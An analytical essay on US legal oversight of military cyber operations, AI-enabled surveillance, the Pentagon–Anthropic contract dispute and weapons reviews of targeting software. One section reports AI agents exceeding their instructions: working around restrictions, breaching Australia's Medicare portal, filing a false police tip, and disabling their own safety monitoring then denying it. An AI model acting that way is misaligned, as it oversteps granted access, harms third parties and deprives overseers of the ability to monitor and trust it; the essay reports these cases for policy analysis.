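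| US Cyber Command, at medium or high estimated risk | The defence secretary or a delegate | The defence committees, within 48 hours afterwards |

*Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* (Ravert, 2026) gives three reasons why Congress has trouble overseeing drones and cyber operations: the operations are fast, most fall short of "war", and oversight is divided between committees. The committees do not share information easily. If the CIA and Cyber Command both targeted the same port, two groups of legislators might each see only half of the campaign.

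### The 48-hour notice

A quarterly briefing can come three months after the event, so Congress required faster notice of more sensitive operations. The defence act for fiscal year 2018 required the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after any "sensitive military cyber operation". At first the term covered offensive operations in general, if the armed forces intended them to have effects outside the places where they were already fighting. The 2019 act renumbered the provision as section 395 of title 10 without changing its scope.

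The 2020 act narrowed the reporting duty by adding a risk test. It also widened the duty by deleting words that had limited notice of defensive operations to those outside the Pentagon's networks. A year later Congress rewrote the whole definition, which now depends on an operation's target instead of where it takes place.

The current text, in the U.S. Code, covers offensive and defensive cyber operations by the armed forces against a country or a foreign terrorist organisation, unless the United States is in publicly acknowledged hostilities with it. The operation must also meet one of five conditions. The military must have determined that it will:

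- "have a medium or high collateral effects estimate", which concerns expected harm to anything other than the target
- "have a medium or high intelligence gain or loss", for instance because using a way into a network may reveal it
- "have a medium or high probability of political retaliation", according to the political-military assessment in the plan for the operation
- "have a medium or high probability of detection when detection is not intended"
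- "result in medium or high collateral effects", which seems meant for harm that the estimate missed

The defence secretary may also add any operation he or she considers appropriate. Covert actions are exempt, as are training exercises to which every affected country has consented.

The statute does not define "medium". The Defence Department grades its own operations, and a planner who grades every risk as low does not have to notify legislators. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that even the version without the risk test would not change the oversight of intrusions that prepare for a later conventional attack.

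Section 395 makes an exception for acknowledged hostilities. A president who denies that a conflict amounts to hostilities therefore avoids the 60-day limit of the War Powers Resolution but has to report risky cyber operations against that opponent under section 395. President Trump told Congress that hostilities with Iran had ended by 1 May 2026. If so, a risky cyber operation against Iran in the following weeks required a notice within 48 hours, though the same operation in March, during the acknowledged war, did not.

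A neighbouring provision, section 396, applies regardless of risk. It requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved the capability for that use under international law. Notice therefore depends on how lawyers have classified the tool. The section would not cover software that an agency regards as a means of access rather than a weapon.

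### Standing permission since 2018

The 2019 act also gave the Pentagon permission, with no expiry date, to respond to cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. If the president and the defence secretary determine that one of these countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the US government or people in cyberspace, they may order Cyber Command to disrupt it on foreign networks. The response must be "appropriate and proportional". The defence committees must receive notice within 48 hours of each operation, and they and the intelligence and foreign affairs committees receive an annual report on the attacks. The law professor Robert Chesney, whom Deeks quotes, considered the permission a very narrow authorisation to use military force. In December 2022 Congress added a similar permission to respond to any foreign power's campaign against the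 government or critical infrastructure, if the president determines that one is under way.

The executive branch also relaxed its own approval process in 2018. Under President Obama, agencies had to agree on offensive cyber operations, and they once argued for weeks over whether to warn other countries before sabotaging servers there that the Islamic State used. President Trump set out the new process in a classified memorandum, NSPM-13. According to Deeks, his administration apparently delegated far more decisions to military commanders and gave other agencies less say. Legislators had to press the White House for months to see the memorandum, and saw it only in March 2020.

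In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Pentagon told the armed forces to "defend forward", meaning to disrupt hostile activity at its source, even when that activity falls below the level of armed conflict. Cyber Command called its version "persistent engagement", meaning constant contact with opponents on foreign networks. Under this doctrine, a commander works under a general delegation and does not submit each intrusion to the White House for review, let alone to Congress. Most of the loosening of control over individual cyber operations therefore happened before capable AI agents existed.

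### Contractors and criminal groups in 2026

Congress seems to have left both sections unchanged in its latest defence act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no change to either, and notes that the act forbids spending money to modify the powers of Cyber Command's commander. The developments in 2026 concerned who may do the hacking.

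In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a pilot programme for cyber operations by contractors to its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, as Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) reports. Contractors already supply tools, but only uniformed personnel may use them to break into an adversary's network, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). Section 395 applies to operations "carried out by the armed forces". An operation by a contractor under a military commander's orders probably qualifies, but Congress should say so in the bill.

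On 12 August the president went further for one class of target, foreign criminal groups. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which vetted American companies, under federal supervision, spy on and disrupt these groups' computers. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must approve every operation in writing. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

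Section 395 would not normally apply to these operations, because neither the companies nor the federal investigators who supervise them belong to the armed forces. The covert action law might not apply either, because it exempts traditional law-enforcement activities and the memorandum describes the programme as part of federal law enforcement operations. The two officials must report on the programme every year to the president's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director. The memorandum's public text does not require a report to Congress, but there is also a classified annex, and committees can still demand testimony.

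The programme may target only criminals, but the memorandum presumes that a foreign group is independent of its government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. States often use criminals as a front. Two law-enforcement officials could therefore approve, as crime-fighting, an operation against a group that works for a foreign intelligence service, and that service may see the operation as an attack by the United States.

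### Deeks's case against autonomous cyber tools

All these arrangements assume that a person decides to act and that someone else has an opportunity to object, or at least to find out soon enough to influence what happens next. Deeks argued in 2020 that autonomous tools would remove that opportunity. Militaries want such tools because attacks arrive faster than people can react. One Pentagon system was already inspecting three million packets of data a second. If a tool only blocks attacks inside its owner's network, legislators lose little, because governments may generally repel attacks without asking them. The problem arises when a tool can enter other networks and do serious harm there. Once a government has switched it on, nobody can consult the legislature about a particular exchange, which may be over in seconds.

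The 48-hour notice doesn't solve this, since two automated systems could escalate a long way in two days. Deeks acknowledges that cyber exchanges have rarely escalated. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, whom the article cites, say this is partly because a state that wants to hit back may have no way into the right network when it needs one. Autonomous tools could find a way in faster, which would weaken that constraint. They would also make it harder for a government to signal its intentions, because its own operators may not know in advance what the tools will attack.

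Two such tools may also react to each other in ways that neither side planned, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden stock market crashes. A third country could provoke this deliberately. Because attackers usually route their traffic through other people's computers, an automatic counterattack might hit a country uninvolved in the original attack. The United States has said that it considers an attacker's identity and intent when deciding whether a cyber operation is a use of force. Deeks thought it virtually impossible for the software of 2020 to judge intent. Today's models can write a plausible assessment of an attacker's motives, but they would have little evidence to base it on in the first seconds of an attack.

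Legislators would also have trouble reconstructing events afterwards. Reporters cannot visit the scene of a cyber exchange and interview troops, and few members of Congress could follow a technical account of one. Deeks cites a US programme for collecting telephone records that the government partly declassified in 2013. Staff at the National Security Agency had no common understanding of how the system worked, so they unintentionally misdescribed it to the court that supervised it. A committee that relies on briefings from a system's operators could be misinformed in the same way.

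Because defence ministries employ the people who build and run the tools, Deeks expects them to gain influence over foreign and justice ministries. But limits have to be written into the software beforehand, which gives diplomats and civilian lawyers a chance to shape them that they lack when a commander makes decisions in the field. In the United States, military lawyers review weapons and advise commanders without consulting other departments. Deeks suggests that those departments may insist on a say when the software embodies a disputed reading of international law. Deeks also expects computer scientists to gain influence at the expense of lawyers within each department.

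Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box* extends the argument from cyber tools to national security AI in general. The two boxes are the secrecy that surrounds military and intelligence work and the difficulty of explaining how a machine-learning system reached its output. A senator with a security clearance may see how a secret system is used but still be unable to interpret its output, while an outside computer scientist who could interpret it has no clearance.

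### Approving the rules in advance

One reply is that a legislature doesn't need to be consulted during an exchange if it has already decided which opponents a tool may act against and what effects are acceptable. It could then check compliance afterward. Deeks accepts much of this, and notes that a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a human decision-maker. Software can record every command it issued, while a person may misremember or conceal the reasons for a bad decision.

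The 2019 permission to respond to four named countries shows how advance approval can restrain an autonomous tool. The government must know who is attacking before it can rely on that permission. A tool that retaliates against any attacker would not qualify unless its designers limited it to attacks with features typical of those four states. Even then, Deeks points out, another country could imitate those features to provoke a conflict. The president might also claim constitutional power to use the tool without permission from Congress.

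Advance approval works best for a tool with a narrow task, such as disabling servers that are flooding a US network with traffic, because legislators can understand the task and its likely side effects. It works much less well for an AI agent that chooses how to pursue its goal, because legislators can approve the goal and still know little about what the agent will do. The rules would have to forbid particular effects, and somebody would have to test whether the agent obeys them when breaking them would help it reach its goal.

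### When is it one operation?

Suppose an officer tells an AI agent to degrade a rival's military logistics over six months. The agent breaks into 400 networks, abandons some, returns to others, and starts copies of itself to work in parallel. The officer could count this as one operation because there was one order, as 400 because each network was a separate target, or as some number in between by counting the companies that own the networks.

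Section 395 does not define where one operation stops and the next begins. With human teams this was usually clear, because planners wrote up each operation separately, with its own assessment of the risk of retaliation. Automation had begun to make these boundaries less clear before the current generation of agents. A Washington Post report that Deeks cites described a proposed National Security Agency system for managing "potentially millions of implants", or pieces of hidden software on other people's machines. Agents make the boundaries harder still to identify because they can also choose the next target, so no planner writes up the individual intrusion.

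Legislators may not be notified promptly, or at all, whether the military counts the whole order or each intrusion as one operation. If it counts the order, the combined risk is probably at least medium, so the operation must be reported. But the report is due within 48 hours "following such operation", and an agent with a standing order may not finish for years. If it counts each intrusion, the deadlines come quickly, but the military may grade all 400 as low-risk and report none.

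The 2019 permission depends on whether an adversary is conducting a campaign, so the government may add up many small intrusions into American networks to justify a response. Adding up the government's own operations in the same way would help with reporting to legislators, but section 395 does not require it.

### 400 small risks

Suppose each of the agent's 400 intrusions has a 0.5% chance of a serious unintended effect, such as shutting down a hospital's computers. The figure is invented, but a planner could reasonably call a risk of one in 200 low. If the intrusions are independent, the chance that none has such an effect is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one serious effect is therefore about 87%, and the expected number is two.

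The same arithmetic applies to human hackers. A team with enough people for 20 intrusions would run a risk of just under 10%, and enough labour for another 380 would raise it to 87%. The comparison also holds only if agents are no more careless than people. If agents were ten times as careful, with a 0.05% chance of a serious effect per intrusion, the risk over 400 intrusions would fall to 18%, still nearly twice that of the human team carrying out 20.

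AI agents probably don't fail independently, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. If a flaw makes one copy misread a certain kind of hospital network, the other copies will probably misread it too. In the table, the risk of each intrusion stays at 0.5%, and only the correlation between failures changes.

| How the 400 intrusions fail | Chance of any serious effect | Average number of serious effects, if there are any |
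|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 87% | 2.3 |
| In 20 groups of 20, each group failing as a whole | 10% | 21 |
| All together | 0.5% | 400 |

The expected number of serious effects is two in every row. Shared flaws make accidents rarer but much larger, so a long run without accidents would be weaker evidence of safety for identical agents than for separate human teams. A reviewer who sees one intrusion at a time would miss the danger in all three cases.

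The August 2026 memorandum has the same weakness. It bars the two officials from approving an action if death or serious injury is "likely" to result. An action with a 0.5% chance of killing someone passes that test, and so does each of 400 such actions, although together they would probably kill someone if the risks were independent. The public text has no rule for adding up the risks. It does encourage the programme's managers to use automation to streamline their work, which could raise the number of operations the two officials can approve.

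Congress could learn the total from the quarterly briefing under section 394. The briefing covers "any military activities or operations in cyberspace", with no risk test, so it should include the 400 intrusions however the military counts them. If the defence committees asked for the number of intrusions and the estimated risk of each, their staff could do this sum, though up to three months late and relying on the department's estimates.

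### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The best recent evidence on unintended actions by AI agents comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, including those of US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

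OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by the middle of that month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The most diplomatically serious case happened in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If the agent had belonged to Cyber Command, the United States would have broken into an ally's government system without any official deciding to.

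These cases cannot be used to replace the invented 0.5% with a real rate, because that would require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. They also do not show how a military agent would behave. An armed force might confine its agents more strictly than a company does, but it would also ask them to break through other people's defences. An agent trained to treat most barriers as obstacles would still have to recognise the few it must not cross.

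The delays are more directly relevant to the reporting rules. Australia's government did not learn of the June breach until September. Anthropic took two months to detect and report another case, in which a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. The 48-hour deadline in section 395 runs from the operation, not its discovery, so in a military case with similar delays it would have passed long before anyone knew there was something to report.

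A legislature that relies on machine logs to make review easier would need assurance that the agent, and preferably the unit that runs it, cannot alter them. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said that the agents might only have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. It still found out what they had done, so enough evidence must have survived outside their control.

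## Can AI widen surveillance without a warrant or new legal authority?

Officials generally need a warrant for wiretaps and house searches, so they must first persuade a judge that they have good reason to look. Military and cyber operations mostly do not have to meet this review threshold. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a "search". Like the Fourth Amendment, most surveillance law regulates how the government obtains information much more than what it does with information it already has.

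That arrangement was tolerable while analysis took a lot of staff time. An agency could store far more than its staff could read, so most people in its files escaped scrutiny. AI greatly reduces the staff time needed to read and match records. It can't give an agency data it has no authority to obtain, but it lets the agency learn much more from data it already holds, buys or finds in public.

### One profile, step by step

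Suppose an agency wants to know who organises protests in a large city. It never asks a judge for anything.

| Step | What the agency does | Why it thinks it needs no warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys three months of phone location records from a data broker, a company that resells information from apps | The broker sells willingly |
| 2 | Finds where each phone spends the night and looks up the address in property records | The property records are public |
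| 3 | Runs face and number-plate recognition on footage from the city's own street cameras | Anyone in the street could have seen the same thing |
| 4 | Has a language model read each person's public posts and list their friends, opinions and plans | The person published the posts |
| 5 | Joins the results into one file per person | It obtains nothing new |

The finished file might show where a woman sleeps, which clinic she visits, whom she meets on Thursdays and what she thinks of the president. The first step has the weakest legal basis, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 weakened it further. The last step exposes her the most, and no general rule of US search law applies to it.

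Investigators could always have built such a file by hand. To use invented figures, suppose each file took an analyst 80 hours at $50 an hour. Files on 100,000 people would then cost $400 million and occupy 4,000 analysts for a year. If software did the same work for $5 a person, the files would cost $500,000. A determined agency could already learn most of this about one suspect. It can now afford to learn it about people it does not suspect of anything. It would also make more mistakes. If 1% of the files mixed up two people, 1,000 would be wrong, and nobody would be checking each one.

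### When do small observations add up to a search?

A police officer may follow a car through the streets without a warrant. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that this was a search, but the majority relied on the fact that the police had physically attached the tracker, and that reasoning would not protect anyone tracked through a phone. Five justices went further in separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought short-term tracking on public roads was acceptable but four weeks of it was not, because nobody expects the police to record every trip for that long. Justice Sotomayor worried that the government could combine such records to learn about a person's politics, religion and sex life.

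This applies aggregation to searches, treating a set of observations as a search even though no single one would be. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court adopted a version of it. The police had obtained records of the phone masts to which a robbery suspect's phone connected. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It left open whether a shorter period would count.

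The U.S. Supreme Court closed that gap on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to require Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Google produced an hour of anonymous data on 19 phones, then two hours on a smaller group, then three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to be a search. The Court disagreed, by six votes to three. Exempting short periods would have invited the kind of evasion that presidents have practised with the 60-day clock for hostilities. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* gives the example of a pair of two-hour requests separated by fifteen minutes.

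*Chatrie* therefore protects phone location more firmly than *Carpenter* did, but it does so by making aggregation unnecessary for that kind of data. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the nature of the information the government seeks now matters, not the amount. That helps a person whose phone the police track for ten minutes, but it does little for someone when an agency combines their property records, public posts and appearances on city cameras, since none of those clearly belongs to a protected category. The Court also wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". It meant this as a protection, but a government lawyer could use it to argue that a lawful look at public posts does not become a search because software inferred an illness from them.

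Defence lawyers read the ruling more broadly. *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argues that police should now need a warrant to use networks of number-plate cameras, since these can also reconstruct a person's past movements. A 2021 federal appeals court ruling gives that argument some support. Baltimore had hired planes to photograph the whole city by day at a resolution that showed people only as dots. The court held that using the images to track people was still a search, partly because police could identify the dots by checking them against street cameras and number-plate readers. A court that applied this reasoning to step 5 would have to consider what the joined data reveals, but the Supreme Court has never required courts to do so.

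### Data the government buys

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both involved records the government forced a company to hand over. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither case decided whether buying similar records is a search, and courts still have not settled the question.

The argument for letting the government buy personal data without a warrant is that the Fourth Amendment limits its power to intrude, and buying data is not an intrusion. A hedge fund or a foreign spy can buy the same data, so it would be odd if only the FBI needed a judge's permission. The government can also cite the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a business, such as the cheques they deposit at a bank.

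The case against buying location data without a warrant seems stronger after *Chatrie*. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location data because people do not really choose to share it when they use a phone in ordinary ways. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* explains that the test considers how sensitive the data is and whether the person shared it so that the company could use it. Somebody who lets a weather app see their location has not agreed to tell the police where they were last night, whether the police demand the record or pay for it. But a judge who accepts this could still hold that a voluntary sale involves no search by the government, and agencies have little reason to stop buying the data until a judge rules otherwise.

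### Searching messages that agencies already hold

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, allows the National Security Agency to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. The targets must be abroad, but some of them write to Americans, so the databases contain Americans' messages too. FBI staff can search their share of the data for an American by name or email address. Since 2024 they have needed approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, but generally not from a judge.

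Privacy advocates want a warrant requirement for these searches, which the law calls queries. In 2024 a House amendment to require one failed in a 212–212 tie. A federal judge in Brooklyn later ruled that such queries are separate searches and generally need a warrant, even if the original collection was lawful. Her reasoning would be important for AI if higher courts adopted it, because it applies the Constitution to looking through data the government already has.

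Even then, a warrant rule written for searches by name would probably miss some uses of AI. The statute defines a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve Americans' communications. Suppose a model instead analyzed all the conversations in the database and ranked them by how closely they resembled those of known smugglers. An American's messages could rank highest although nobody had typed that person's name, and it isn't obvious that this would count as a query about an American.

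Section 702 lapsed in 2026 after Congress did not renew it. Following several short postponements, a final attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported on 12 June. President Trump had made the debate more heated by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing-finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Collection continued after the lapse because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that legislators were in no hurry to act.

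Sledge reports that by 20 November Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were pressing to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates, who have long wanted a warrant requirement, opposed renewing it without major reforms.

### Britain's lighter regime for bulk datasets

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence agencies need a warrant to keep or examine a "bulk personal dataset", meaning a set of personal data on many people, most of whom are of no interest to them. The requirement applies whether the agencies bought the data, downloaded it or received it from another department. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. American law mostly has no comparable threshold.

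Parliament lowered that threshold in 2024 for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of the agency, rather than a minister, now authorises the use of such a dataset. A judicial commissioner must still approve, but can approve a whole category at once. After that, the agency can add datasets to the category without going back to the commissioner.

Under the old rule, an agency needed a minister's signature to keep files that any student could download, such as news articles, academic papers and official records. The government argued that this made no sense. The agencies particularly wanted such data to train machine-learning models. Training requires large quantities of ordinary text and images, and nobody doing it intends to look up a particular person. After hearing these arguments, David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords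 who reviewed the law for the government in 2023, recommended less strict rules.

Civil liberties groups objected that a "low" expectation of privacy is vague, and that the agencies make the first judgment about what it covers. The Act lists factors to consider, such as whether people made the data public themselves and how widely known it is. Read broadly, the category could include millions of social media posts or photographs of faces. Critics also cited the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that even public information can fall within a person's private life when a state systematically collects and stores it.

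The government's argument is persuasive for an encyclopaedia and much less so for a scrape of a social network. A deeper problem is that the test applies to one dataset at a time. A list of company directors, an archive of local newspapers and a collection of public photographs might each pass, but a model that matched them could produce a file that would fail. The factors listed in the Act don't cover what a dataset reveals once an agency combines it with the others it holds. British agencies must at least justify to someone outside the agency why they keep each kind of data. American agencies usually don't have to do this when they download public data.

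### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over this gap in the law. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were only contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used its model.

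In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) took the order to imply that the Pentagon would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

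Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. It had a similar worry about surveillance, since Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If that is correct, a promise to obey existing law does not answer this second objection.

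Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second implied that Claude was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" comply.

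The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Even so, on 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

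Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court also set aside the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

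On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the definition required no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

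Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As of early December 2026, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, while the California court has ruled against the wider bans. Appeals in both cases could take years. Neither court had to decide whether using AI to watch Americans on a large scale would be legal.

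### What "lawful" leaves open

A contract that permits any lawful use restricts the buyer no more than the law does. The Pentagon would need a warrant or a court order to tap an American's phone in the United States, but the law would place few limits on building the protest files described earlier. Executive-branch lawyers also decide first what is lawful, as they do with what counts as "hostilities". In a January 2021 memo to Congress, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data that it buys. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier would have to accept that reading unless a court rejected it.

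The Privacy Act of 1974 also forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their right to free speech, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. Under a 1981 executive order, intelligence agencies follow internal rules on information about Americans. But a president can change the executive order, and an agency can create a file that breaks the Privacy Act without asking a judge first. The people in the protest files would have to find out about them and then sue.

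The Pentagon replies that elected officials, not a software company, should set the limits on military power. MeriTalk reports that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said that in one meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. The judge in California found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

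In principle, the Pentagon has the better argument. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives, the company could drop its restrictions in the next contract, and "mass surveillance" is no more precise a term than "hostilities". The Pentagon can also easily get round a supplier's refusal, because Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX have all agreed to let it use their AI on classified networks for all lawful purposes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. But the Pentagon's argument assumes that the company is trying to override limits set by elected officials, and Congress has set hardly any limits on the analysis of data that an agency already has.

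*Chatrie* raised the same problem on a smaller scale. The police first asked Google for further data on all 19 phones, and settled for nine "only because Google insisted", as Justice Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion. She thought a judge should have set that limit. Google has since gone further than the Court did, moving users' location histories onto their own phones in 2025. It says it can no longer carry out such warrants.

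### Known programmes and feared ones

The best-documented part of the example is the purchase of data. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in its 2021 memo that its staff had searched purchased location records from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that data for sale covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as material that agencies could once collect only by targeting a person. More recently, the FBI's purchases of location data came up at a Senate hearing. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* reports that Wyden called the practice "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment" and thought AI made it particularly dangerous. But he was describing what AI makes possible, which is weaker evidence than a description of a system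 in use.

The clearest examples of government using AI to read and join such data are in immigration enforcement. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas whose visas it could cancel. In April Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the software company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for a system to help choose people for deportation and track their departure. Both programmes mainly concern foreigners, who have fewer legal protections than citizens when the government decides whether they may stay. They show that agencies are willing to pay for this kind of analysis, but public accounts contain little information about how accurate it is.

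No comparable evidence has emerged of a Pentagon programme that combines purchased location data, camera footage and online posts into files on Americans on a mass scale. The court's account of the Anthropic dispute describes an argument over contract language and mentions no surveillance project that the company refused to support. The Pentagon may simply have objected to a supplier's restriction on principle. But secrecy makes the lack of evidence hard to interpret. The National Security Agency's telephone-records programme needed court orders, yet it stayed secret for years until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. An agency that analyses data it already holds may need no order at all, so there might be no court file to leak.

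## Which AI systems escape weapons reviews and arms treaties?

Weapons law, like surveillance law, has a gap for software. Its reviews and treaties apply mainly to physical objects such as shells, tanks and aircraft, so the software that picks a rocket's target may not need the legal review that a new rocket needs.

These rules apply when a government develops a weapon, plans an exercise or exports a drone, so in principle they can stop a dangerous system earlier than rules on hostilities could. But each rule depends on a definition, and the government that wants the system is usually the first to decide whether the definition covers it.

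### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Its lawyers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target or whether it will hit civilians just as readily. The state conducts the review itself and doesn't have to publish the result, and no international body checks it.

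More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia, but the United States, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The United States reviews new weapons anyway, under a Defence Department policy dating from 1974. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges the other states outside the protocol to do the same. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate insisted that each state would carry out legal reviews only "in accordance with its own obligations", according to a United Nations transcript.

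Many members of the protocol may not carry out reviews either. Specialists usually count about 20 states known to have a regular procedure. Article 36 also covers acquisition, so members must review the weapons they import. But an importer may have no access to a drone's software, and therefore little chance of predicting what the drone will attack.

### Is targeting software a weapon?

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets but formally leaves the decision to a person. Suppose an air force buys a program that ranks buildings by how likely it is that an enemy commander is inside. An officer approves each strike, and the aircraft drop bombs that lawyers cleared decades ago. The air force could argue that it has no new weapon to review, because the program destroys nothing by itself.

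That argument has some force. Commanders have long relied on maps, satellite pictures and intelligence analysts, and states do not review analysts under Article 36. The officer must still follow the law on each attack, including the duty to check that the target is military. A requirement to review every program that influences an attack would also cover weather forecasting software.

The case for reviewing these programs rests on the purpose of the review, which is to discover before a war that a way of fighting will produce unlawful attacks. A flaw in the ranking program can cause the same error in every strike, whereas an analyst who misjudges a building makes one mistake. The term "method of warfare" also seems broad enough to include a new way of choosing targets. The officer's approval may add little protection. An officer who receives 60 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has ten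 minutes for each, but only 30 seconds if the program produces 1,200.

The case for review seems stronger for software that nominates particular targets than for software that schedules fuel deliveries. A government could review targeting software without conceding that the law requires it to. But if it does not review the software, Article 36 gives other states no procedure for objecting.

### When does an update make a weapon new?

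Lawyers generally accept that a state must review a weapon again after a modification that changes what the weapon does. An artillery shell stays the same for decades, so one review can cover its whole life. The rule is hard to apply to software because a manufacturer can retrain a target-recognition model every week. A full review of each update would delay corrections that make the weapon safer, but exempting small updates would let a manufacturer make a large change in small steps without review.

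Suppose each update changes how the software classifies 1% of a fixed set of test images, chosen at random each time. After 50 updates, the share of images reclassified at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Lawyers who compared each version with the previous one would never see more than 1% of the classifications change. They would notice the accumulated change if they compared each version with the one they last reviewed.

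### Pentagon approval for autonomous weapons

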